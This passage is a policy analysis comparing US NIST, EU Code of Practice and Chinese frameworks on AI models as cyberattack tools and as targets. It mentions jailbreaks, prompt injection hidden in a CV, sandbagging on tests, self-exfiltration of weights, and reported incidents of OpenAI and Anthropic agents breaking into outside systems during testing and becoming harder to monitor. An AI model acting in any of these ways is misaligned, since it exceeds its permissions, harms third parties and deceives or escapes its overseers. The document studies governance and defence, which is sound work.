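The draft has seven objectives. Before training a new coding model, for example, a company would look at similar models already in use and forecast what its own could do. It would then write *threat profiles*, each describing who might misuse the model, what they would do with it and how that would cause harm. A criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service would get separate profiles even if they wanted the same skill, because they would use it differently.

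For each profile, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It counts only the *marginal risk*, which is the risk the model adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, including other companies' models. This avoids counting crimes that were already easy without the new model. The weakness is that ten successive models could each add only a little risk, yet the tenth could be far more dangerous than the first.

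The second objective is to decide in advance which safeguards each capability would require and what to do if they prove inadequate. The third is to protect the model from unauthorised access.

The fourth objective is measurement, for which the institute separates two tests that the profile's red-teaming action combines. The first measures what the model can do. The company can begin with cheap automated tests and move on to slower, more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Testers should try to get the best performance they can from the model, using better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning, because attackers may do the same. The second measures whether someone can get past the safeguards. It requires a red team with a definite goal, an incentive to reach it and at least as much information as an attacker would have. If the team has less time or skill than real attackers,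 the company can compensate by making the team's task easier.

The remaining objectives cover release and what follows. The company estimates the risk that remains after it adds safeguards, and considers leaving a margin for tricks that attackers haven't discovered yet. If the risk is still too high, it should consider delaying or limiting the release. After release, it monitors for misuse and responds to incidents. It also offers rewards for reporting weaknesses, promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and publishes regular reports.

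The institute does not say how much offensive capability is too much. Each developer compares the remaining risk with its own risk tolerance, so two companies could follow the guidelines, get the same test results and make opposite decisions about release. The institute also describes safeguards as often brittle and the methods for testing them as immature.

### Estimating how much a model helps attackers

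The first draft, from July 2024, had no appendix on cyberattacks. NIST added one in January 2025, along with another on chemical and biological misuse, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The cyber appendix, Appendix E, gives the most detailed advice on offensive capability in either NIST document.

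It describes three ways in which a model could increase the harm from cyberattacks. *Automation* lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources. *Attainment* makes each attack more likely to succeed, for instance by putting well-written phishing messages or rare exploits within reach. *Accessibility* lets more people attempt attacks that used to need an expert. Each of the three changes one term in a simple product:

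losses = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × loss per successful attack

Suppose attackers spend 20% of their time on a task that a model can do for them. With the model, each attack takes 80% as long, so an attacker can make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many attempts in the same period. If nothing else changes, losses rise by a quarter, which is the risk the capability adds. If the model also raised the success rate from 10% to 12%, losses would be 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 times the original.

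The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which gives the 20% example, warns that real effects are unlikely to be so simple. Losses could rise by less than a quarter if the additional targets were harder to break into, or by more if cheaper attacks attracted new attackers. The starting figure is also uncertain, because it should include indirect losses and the cost of defences, and some harms, such as damage to national security, are hard to measure in dollars.

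This method suits common crimes such as ransomware, where there are many attacks to count. For a rare disaster, the institute suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in its likelihood. If an attack on a power grid would cost $100 billion, and a model raised the chance of one from 1% to 1.5% a year, the added risk would be $500 million a year. That figure depends almost entirely on the half-point estimate, which has to come from expert judgment and past cases. The institute advises developers to publish their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

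### Testing for hacking skill

Hacking is easier to test than weapons-building, because a model can attack a real program on an isolated computer without hurting anybody. Appendix E suggests testing models on collections of software with known or planted flaws, and on simulated networks in which a model tries to move between machines undetected. A common format is *capture the flag*, in which the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. Scoring is automatic, since it only requires checking whether the model submitted the right text.

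Many such tests are puzzles from competitions for students or professionals. The puzzles are smaller than real programs, and their designers made sure they could be solved, so success doesn't show that a model could break into a bank's network. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't solve puzzles that experts finish quickly will probably fail at real tasks that take the same experts far longer. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that solves nearly everything, as two models in the British institute's tests did by 2026.

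The range of flaws tested also matters, because skill at finding errors in how a program handles memory is weak evidence of skill at finding design flaws in a login system. A model may have seen the solutions during training or may find them online during the test. Spending affects the result too, because a model that can reason for longer or make more attempts often does better. Testers therefore need to record what they spent and compare it with what a real attacker would be willing to pay.

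Tests before release can't show everything a model could be used to do, because thousands of people look for better ways to use it once it is public. NIST admits that evaluators can't reproduce this search in a few weeks, and it suggests estimating the likely gains in capability and adding them to the test results.

### Limiting help without stopping defenders

Appendix E recommends that models refuse openly malicious requests, together with other measures. The institute doesn't expect refusals alone to solve the problem, because attackers can pose as defenders or split an attack into requests that are each harmless.

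One option is to require accounts and look at how each customer uses the model over time, which may reveal a pattern that no single request shows. But security researchers can produce a similar pattern, so telling them from attackers is still difficult, though less so than with a single request.

Another is a staged release, in which trusted organisations get a model before the public does and use it to find and fix software flaws. How much this helps depends on how fast people install the fixes. Many are slow, and large numbers of old systems can no longer receive updates, so early access may reveal flaws in them that nobody will fix.

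A third approach is to make the model's output less useful to criminals, without guessing who is asking. The institute's example is a visible mark on AI-generated video of a real person, which makes the video less useful for fraud. There is no obvious equivalent for exploits, since a defender testing a system needs code that works.

### Theft as a route to misuse

AI 800-1 is mostly about people who are allowed to use a model but use it to do harm, which the institute calls *unauthorised use*. Its third objective is about people who get hold of the model without permission, which the institute calls *unauthorised access*. A jailbreak is unauthorised use, because the customer was allowed to talk to the model, while breaking into a data centre to copy the weights is unauthorised access. This distinction is close to the one between misuse and the security of an AI system, and it is clearer than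 anything in the profile's definition of Information Security.

The developer first asks whether a stolen copy would significantly increase the risk of misuse. If so, it considers who might want the model, including its own employees, and how skilled they are. It can hire people to attempt a break-in. Suggested protections include blocking large transfers of data out of the company, limiting how many staff can reach the weights, and requiring two people to approve access.

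The institute also advises developers to wait until the risk of theft is low enough before developing a model whose safety depends on secrecy. If they learn that the risk has risen, they should adjust or halt development until it is under control. This is one of the strongest recommendations in the draft because it applies before the model is finished.

Protection against theft matters more for models that can aid cyberattacks than for some other dangerous models. Appendix E notes that people who want such a model, possibly including states, may be able to steal it through a cyberattack. The biological appendix, by contrast, suggests that checks on users and limits on access can handle many risks from unsophisticated actors, and that a developer may not need the highest level of protection for its weights unless it expects well-resourced attackers.

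The draft covers security only where it affects misuse. The third objective would hardly apply to the theft of a harmless translation model. None of the seven objectives covers poisoned training data, hijacked agents or attacks that disable a service. The institute also excludes accidental harm, which would leave out most cases of a model breaking into a system without being told to. Developers would need the profile or other security guidance for much of what the draft omits.

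The wording of the third objective changed between drafts. BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* describes the first draft's objective as managing the risks of model theft. The second draft tells developers to protect the model from unauthorised access "if necessary". The institute revised the guidelines to make them more useful to developers of open-weight models, and it probably added "if necessary" for them, since anyone can download their weights without stealing them. Because publishing a model's weights is almost impossible to reverse, the institute suggests that developers consider offering the model through their own service first, to see how people use it.

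### An unfinished draft

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order five days after the second draft came out. Comments on the draft closed on 15 March 2025. By June 2026, NIST had apparently not issued a final version or a replacement, though it had published two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 on the statistics of model evaluations and AI 800-4 on findings from workshops and a review of research.

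In 2025, ExecutiveGov reported that NIST planned to use the draft as one of four sources for a set of guides on securing AI systems. Many companies may therefore receive the institute's guidance on misuse as part of advice on protecting their own AI.

The profile, by contrast, was final in July 2024 after several drafts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). NIST appears to have left it unchanged since, and in January 2026 its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still directed readers to the July 2024 version. NIST's finished guidance therefore still had both risks in the single Information Security category, while its fuller treatment of misuse remained a draft. NIST has since separated the two risks in another draft, the Cyber AI Profile, which has one focus area for securing AI systems and another for countering AI-enabled attacks.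 An executive order of June 2026 made advanced cyber capabilities the basis for designating certain models.

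## July 2025: the EU Code of Practice separates cyber offence from model security

On 10 July 2025, six months after the second American draft on misuse, the EU published its Code of Practice, which sets separate duties for a model's danger to others and for the model's own security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models carry *systemic risk*, which is roughly a risk that comes with capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models and could spread widely enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole.

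### The duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns these duties into ten commitments. Commitments 2 to 5 cover the risks a model poses to the world, Commitment 6 covers theft and unauthorised access, and Commitment 9 covers incidents.

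The Act itself draws the line less sharply. Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists "circumvention of safety measures" next to model theft among the things that cybersecurity protection for these models should take into account. A jailbreak circumvents safety measures, so a lawyer could argue that jailbreaks are a cybersecurity problem. Samwald and colleagues put protection against jailbreaks under Commitment 5, with the other safeguards against misuse, and limited Commitment 6 to unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. This seems sensible, because the people who train models to refuse harmful requests and run filters can do more about a jailbreak than the people who guard the data centre.

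If a company that has signed the code trains a model that is unusually good at programming and wants to sell access to it in the EU, it has to examine the model separately as a possible means of attack and as a possible target.

### Could the model help attackers?

Signatories must consider *cyber offence* for every model the chapter applies to, so a company cannot start by deciding that hacking is irrelevant to its product. The other three systemic risks they must consider are loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

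Appendix 1.4 defines cyber offence as risks "from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can add to this risk by letting less skilled people carry out such attacks, or by increasing the damage attackers can do. The examples are finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing exploits, using them in real operations, and scaling up attacks. The definition does not include model theft, data poisoning or prompt injection, whereas NIST's Information Security category covers these as well as offensive capability.

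The words "large-scale" and "sophisticated" leave out most everyday crime. That could be a weakness because, according to 2026 evidence from Britain's NCSC, AI mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. A hundred thousand simple break-ins would be large-scale but not sophisticated. A signatory might still have to consider them, since it must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones, including risks to public security and critical sectors. But it would have more room to argue that the risk was not systemic.

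The company next writes *risk scenarios*, which describe how the harm might come about. For example, a ransomware gang might use the model to attack hundreds of hospitals in a week, or a hostile state might use it to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. The company also gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past incidents, experts' opinions and the abilities of rival models.

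The company then tests the model. Appendix 3 requires the testers to get at least as much out of it as the attackers in each scenario could. To match the ransomware gang, they need prompts, tools and extra model training as good as the gang would use. Matching the hostile state takes far more, perhaps more than any company could manage. The choice of scenarios therefore partly determines how hard the tests are, and a company that considered only amateur attackers would get reassuring results.

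The testers must also try the model in the form customers will use. If the company plans to sell an agent that can run commands, testing it only as a chatbot is not enough. The testers must guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. If appropriate, they should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Separate tests cover the safeguards, as in AI 800-1, the American draft.

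The code has firmer rules than the American draft about who tests the models. Independent evaluators, as well as the company, must test the model for each systemic risk. The company can skip independent testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator available, or if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that has been through the process. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests.

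Testing covers a model's capabilities and its *propensities*, or what it tends to do. One propensity on the code's list is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the law or the interests it protects. AI 800-1 excludes accidental harm, but a signatory to the code would have to consider whether its model might break into a system without being told to. Such a break-in could count as loss of control as well as cyber offence.

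Finally, the company estimates how likely each kind of harm is and how severe it would be. It can give a range of probabilities and a range of losses in euros, or use words such as "moderate" and "critical". The American appendix on cyberattacks has a formula for calculating how much a model adds to expected losses. The code has no equivalent, so two companies could describe the same risk in ways that are hard to compare.

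### The decision to proceed

The company should know what its results would mean before it has them. For cyber offence, it must define measurable *risk tiers* based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that the company has thought about that tier before the model reaches it.

For the programming model, the lowest tier might be the ability to use published exploits against neglected systems. A middle tier might be finding new flaws in well-maintained software, and a high tier might be breaking into a defended company without human help. These are only illustrations, because the Code of Practice leaves each company to define its own tiers. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.

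It also needs a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, users may find ways to get more out of the model after release, and somebody may defeat the safeguards. If the model came just below a tier in the tests, the company should probably treat it as having reached that tier.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may keep developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. This is stricter than AI 800-1, under which a developer facing too much risk should "consider" delaying a release. Measure 4.2 also covers use inside the company, which matters if staff run a powerful model for months before customers see it.

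As in the American draft, each company decides for itself what is acceptable, but it must justify the decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model is released, although the office may allow a short delay. It must also include the test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for a company to show only the runs in which the model failed at hacking.

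### Safeguards against misuse

The code uses *safety mitigation* to mean a measure that limits what a model does or who may use it. Commitment 5 requires mitigations to be appropriate and to withstand attempts to defeat them. Samwald and colleagues list eight examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests.

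Staged access, which AI 800-1 also suggests, may be the most useful of these for a model skilled at hacking. The company could start with operating system makers and hospital security teams, then open the model to others if monitoring showed little abuse. Filters and refusals would still be necessary, because vetted users can also lose their passwords or lie about their intentions.

Another example is giving other people tools to reduce the risk. For cyber offence, this could mean a free scanner that finds the kinds of flaw the model is good at exploiting. The code does not go into such detail because the same list also covers biological weapons and manipulation.

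After release, the company has to monitor how people use the model, and the suggested methods include watching known malware, public forums and software repositories. It must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no more dangerous than an earlier one. The company may not take legal action against those evaluators for their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not putting public safety at risk.

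### Could someone steal the model?

The company then considers the same model as a possible target for attackers. A *security mitigation* protects the model and its infrastructure from theft and unauthorised access. Commitment 6 applies throughout the model's life, including during training, until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The company begins with a *Security Goal*, a statement of which attackers it intends to keep out. It must include outside groups that don't work for a state, and also insiders. The glossary describes the outside group quite exactly:

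- about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals
- several months of work on this one operation
- a total budget of up to €1 million
- major attack infrastructure that they already own, but no existing access to the company

This is a serious criminal team, but not a large intelligence service. The company must also consider any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will be able to do. A company whose model could find flaws in a power grid's software would struggle to argue that no state would be interested in the model. But the code sets no capability level at which protection against states becomes compulsory.

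Appendix 4 sets out 25 security objectives, each with one or more controls. Some are ordinary office security, such as filtering emails for phishing and installing software updates, while others are specific to model weights.

| How the weights could get out | Control in Appendix 4 |
|---|---|
| The company loses track of a copy | A secure register of every device and location that stores weights |
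| Someone copies them to a private laptop | Access controls, and alerts when anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Someone intercepts a stored or moving copy | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a protected chip |
| An attacker takes over an employee's account | Multi-factor authentication, and a review of access rights at least every six months |
| An attacker extracts them through a software interface | Limits on the rate of output, and a security review of the interface |
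| A dishonest employee takes them | Background checks and periodic integrity tests |
| The model copies itself out | Sandboxes that isolate the model and any code it runs |

The company must also offer rewards for reports of flaws, employ a team that responds to alarms and have people try to break in. It can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective if it explains the change to the AI Office. It can also introduce the controls in stages as the model becomes more capable.

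Appendix 4 is much more specific than the list of safeguards against misuse. It is easier to check whether a company has a register of its weights than whether its model refuses enough malicious requests. The difference is probably because security engineers have protected valuable files for decades, while methods for stopping misuse of models are new and often fail. The testing rules partly compensate, because they cover a model's dangerous abilities in far more detail than its security. Signatories therefore have precise instructions for measuring misuse risk but only general ones for reducing it.

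### When a model needs no protection from theft

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

The exemption does not apply to Commitments 2 to 5, so the company still has to assess cyber offence. Its customers can misuse the model without stealing it. The company's service may also offer attackers things a download does not, such as computing power and an agent already connected to the right tools. Many criminals who could not run a very large open-weight model themselves could pay for a subscription.

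The code does not specify whether one model must be weaker than another in every respect or only overall. A model could be mediocre at most things but the best in the world at writing exploits. A company would have a weak case for leaving such a model unprotected, because signatories have to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

A closed model could also become exempt within a year of its release if open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in other abilities, as AISI estimated they do in cyber skill.

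The exemption affects protection against tampering as well as theft. Under Commitment 6, an exempt company would no longer have to carry out the Appendix 4 check of training data for signs of tampering. Such tampering can plant a backdoor, which can harm a model's users even if a better model is free to download. The code also lists reviewing training data for poisoning as a way to gather information for a risk assessment, but only as an example. Article 55(1) has no matching exemption, and following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a cautious company would keep the check.

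### Where the two assessments meet

The code does link cyber offence and model security in places. Its listed sources of systemic risk include offensive cyber capability, vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security. The company should therefore estimate a higher risk of cyber offence if its programming model is both good at hacking and easy to steal than if it is only good at hacking. The company must also describe the safety and security mitigations that each risk tier would require, so it should find out whether its data centre is secure enough before the model reaches a dangerous tier.

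The code's definition of an *insider threat* also connects cyber offence to model security, because it includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A model with access to the company's systems might try to copy its own weights elsewhere, which the code calls self-exfiltration, or sabotage the training of another model. A model that is better at breaking into other people's networks is probably also better at getting out of its developer's, so the security team can use the hacking tests to decide how strong a sandbox has to be.

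The two aims also conflict somewhat. Good testing requires giving evaluators details of the model's internal workings and a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which is the version a criminal would most like to steal. Samwald and colleagues recognise the problem and tell companies to secure the access they give, but every additional evaluator is still another possible source of leaks.

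The Code puts both dangers in one class for incident reporting. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for the first report to the AI Office, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
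| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company would thus have five days to report either that spies had copied its weights or that a customer had used its model to break into a bank. The shared limit does little harm, since both events are urgent and other people may need to act. The reports should make the difference clear, because they must name the victim and give the chain of events, and a later version must analyse the root cause, including any safeguard that failed. NIST's profile suggests a much less detailed incident report, in which an attack on an AI system and an attack using one could look the same. Counts of serious breaches under the Code could still mislead, because ten in a year might be ten thefts, ten attacks on third parties or a mixture.

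The measure works less well for small attacks because it covers only serious incidents. A company that closed the account of a customer who had written some malware would often have nothing to report. The company must still track near misses, and its report on a later incident must include any pattern that seems connected to it.

### Article 15 and high-risk systems

Commitment 6 protects the model from theft more than it protects users from a corrupted model. It does not mention prompt injection or attacks that take a service offline. A different part of the AI Act is more relevant when a job applicant hides instructions in a CV.

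The European Commission's *Article 15* applies to *high-risk AI systems*, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, whether or not the model inside is among the most advanced. These systems must withstand outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data or components, inputs that cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The hidden text in the CV is an attempt to change the system's output, so the maker of the recruitment software would have to guard against it.

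But Article 15 does not require the maker to ask whether the software could help anyone attack others. If the recruitment system contained a model that could write exploits, and a recruiter persuaded it to do so, the system might still comply. Article 15 therefore covers AI only as a target, like China's graded protection, while Article 55 covers the most advanced models both as targets and as means of attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems in the cybersecurity provisions of both articles, to which earlier research had paid little attention.

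Companies do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, the AI Act's binding cybersecurity rules apply to the most advanced models but not to a hiring tool that runs on one of them.

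### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model advanced enough for that chapter to matter.

Meta had not signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Companies bound by Article 55 may find it harder to prove compliance without signing, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to do so.

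### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office held technical discussions with the companies. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office still prefers to start with discussion and may use formal powers when that is not enough. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

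The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence among the large-scale risks that providers must address. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and set up a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on enforcement.

The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mondaq describes one group of requests about copyright and training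 data and another about safety and security, including outside testing, monitoring after release, and protection of models against "physical, human and AI-related risks". The security questions thus covered AI systems as a possible danger to the model, much as the code's definition of insider threats does.

Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were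 becoming harder to monitor. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but said they apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

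Recital 115 gives the Commission some support, because it calls for a report when "the development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. But recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. The code is clearer, since it covers development before release and a company's own use of its models. However, it is voluntary, and a fine would have to rest on a breach of the Act. A company that broke its promise under the code might win in court by arguing that the Act did not apply to the model before release or during internal use.

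In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources said that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was still assessing them on 6 December. By then, the Commission had not fined anyone under the rules for these models.

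Checks, as well as fines, can make the duties effective. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. The AI Office already has the legal power to do this. The AI Act lets it request access to a model, including the source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, as a regulation on EUR-Lex explains, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It also needs a secure environment for testing models that may be good at breaking out of one, and in September the Commission was building its own, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

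## September 2025 to 2026: China's second framework and amended Cybersecurity Law

China's first AI Safety Governance Framework sorted risks by type without ranking them. Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, has five levels of risk, and a system's level depends partly on how intelligent it is. The new levels give Chinese organisations a reason to consider offensive capability, although hacking ability is not a separate factor.

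TC260 published the framework with China's national computer emergency response centre. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). According to Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), the committee's reasons for an update after only one year included the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and the spread of open-source models.

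### Where each danger belongs

SESEC reports that Framework 2.0 keeps the first version's inherent and application risks and adds a third group, *derivative risks*, for wider effects on society such as job losses and energy use.

In the second framework, attacks on AI still seem to fall mainly under inherent risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives vulnerability to adversarial attacks as an example. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to securing AI applications, takes its definitions of data poisoning and adversarial attacks from the framework.

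In 2024, TC260 classed the use of AI for cyberattacks as an application risk. It most likely still does, since SESEC found the framework's overall structure unchanged. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) lists malicious exploitation, help with crime and weaponisation, as well as adversarial attacks and poisoning. TC260 therefore separates attacks that use AI from attacks on AI more than NIST does in its Information Security category. The EU Code separates them more firmly still, because it explicitly requires companies to assess cyber offence.

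The new material on open-source models covers both dangers. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. TC260 warns that a flaw in a base model can spread to everything other companies build on it, which is a problem for the security of AI systems. It also warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", which would include models for writing malware.

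The proposed countermeasure is to do more to assess how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. It helps with the first problem, since a company that knows about a flaw can fix its own copy, but not with the second, since a criminal can train an open model to write malware whether or not the model has flaws. Framework 1.0's entry for cyberattacks had a similar mismatch between risk and countermeasure.

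TC260 is more direct about weapons, recommending that sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles be kept out of training. As in the first version, the examples do not include exploits or malicious code. For loss of human control, the committee suggests "circuit breakers" and a one-click means of control for extreme situations. These could stop a model that had started breaking into outside systems without being told to, if someone noticed in time.

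### What an organisation would do

Framework 2.0 arranges its advice by stages in a system's life instead of by audience. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in it. TC260's draft guide of January 2026 turns this approach into a procedure for any organisation that uses AI. The national emergency response centre, two large banks, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the guide.

The measures most relevant to the two dangers are as follows.

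| Stage | Protecting the AI system | Limiting harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Audit open-source code, fix its flaws and check data sources for poisoning | Remove illegal and harmful information from training data |
| Testing | For systems that make major decisions, test resistance to interference and look for backdoors | Test whether safeguards stop illegal or harmful content |
| Deployment | Block prompt injection and check equipment and outside tools for known flaws | Block illegal content and keep answers within the purpose of the business |
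| Operation | Monitor inputs for attacks | Prevent people from using the service to create or spread false and harmful information |
| Retirement | Destroy the weights, training data and settings so that nobody can recover them | No separate measure |

The left-hand column lists ordinary security measures, many of them specific enough for an inspector to check. For instance, a company that runs a model on its own servers should have a firewall, intrusion detection, protection against malicious code and strict access controls.

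The right-hand column is mostly about information. The guide mentions malicious use, but the harm it describes is false and harmful content. The measure most likely to hinder a hacker is keeping answers within the purpose of the business. A bank's chatbot that discusses only accounts and loans would refuse to write an exploit, and no one would have to decide whether the customer was a criminal or a security auditor. This measure is much less useful for general assistants and programming tools, since writing code is part of their purpose.

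### The five risk levels

Framework 2.0 assigns each use of AI one of five risk levels, based on the setting, the AI's level of intelligence and the scale of use. SESEC translates the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

According to the draft guide, an organisation first uses Framework 2.0 to identify the risks of its planned application. It then sets the level by judging the setting, the level of intelligence and other relevant matters together. The guide gives no formula for combining them and leaves the details to national standards on grading. When Framework 2.0 was released, TC260 was still looking for experts to help write such a standard.

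The organisation also assesses how mature each builder's and operator's AI security is, and no company's maturity level may be lower than the application's risk level. For example, if a hospital grades an AI tool for intensive care at the fourth risk level, but the contractor who will run it reaches only the third maturity level, the hospital must get the contractor to improve or find another one.

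The new levels apply alongside those of graded protection. An appendix to the guide tells organisations to build and test their systems under that scheme too, so the same chatbot would have a level under each.

| | Graded protection | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a grade | A network, platform or collection of data | A use of AI |
| Basis of the grade | Harm if someone damaged the system or its data leaked | Setting, level of intelligence and scale |
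| Highest level | 5, for especially serious harm to national security | Extremely serious risk |
| Effect of a higher level | Stricter controls and more frequent tests | In the draft guide, more mature builders and operators |
| Legal force | A duty under the Cybersecurity Law | Advisory |

### Whether hacking skill could raise the level

A model that can plan and carry out a long attack is probably capable in other ways too, so its level of intelligence should be high. If the imaginary Shanghai company gave its chatbot a model very good at exploiting software, the chatbot's AI risk level might rise, though its grade under graded protection would stay at level 3.

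TC260's draft guide makes such a review more likely. It says the operator should repeat its safety tests every year and whenever monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a significant change in the setting, intelligence or scale, the operator should also check whether its safety design still works. If it doesn't, the operator goes back to the planning stage, where it sets the risk level. But the listed tests cover only content, machines that move and major decisions, so the company could run all the tests that applied to a model it knew had become much more intelligent and learn nothing about the model's ability to attack other people's computers.

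Level of intelligence is also a rough measure of hacking skill. A specialised model might write excellent exploits but be mediocre at everything else, so an overall measure could rank it below a harmless model that reasons well about law or medicine.

The other two factors, scale and setting, suit accidents better than misuse. Scale is a sensible measure when the people at risk are the users, because a wrong answer about medicines does more damage if millions of people read it. But a cyberattack needs only one malicious customer. A hacking agent with 50 criminal subscribers could do far more harm than a translation app with 50 million users, but it would score much lower on scale. For setting, a company grades the use it intends, so the grade for a homework helper would not account for a customer who asks it for an exploit.

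A cautious company could still raise the risk level because of a model's hacking ability alone. It must identify risks before it sets the level, and it could decide that help with cyberattacks was serious enough to justify a higher level even if the model had a modest number of users. But neither the three factors nor the draft guide requires it to, whereas the EU Code requires risk tiers for cyber offence.

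Open-weight models are harder to grade because the levels apply to uses of AI, and a model on a download site has no setting or user base until someone installs it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, a new Chinese open-source model, matched the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Unlike a Chinese hospital that installed such a model, a ransomware gang that downloaded it would not grade its own use.

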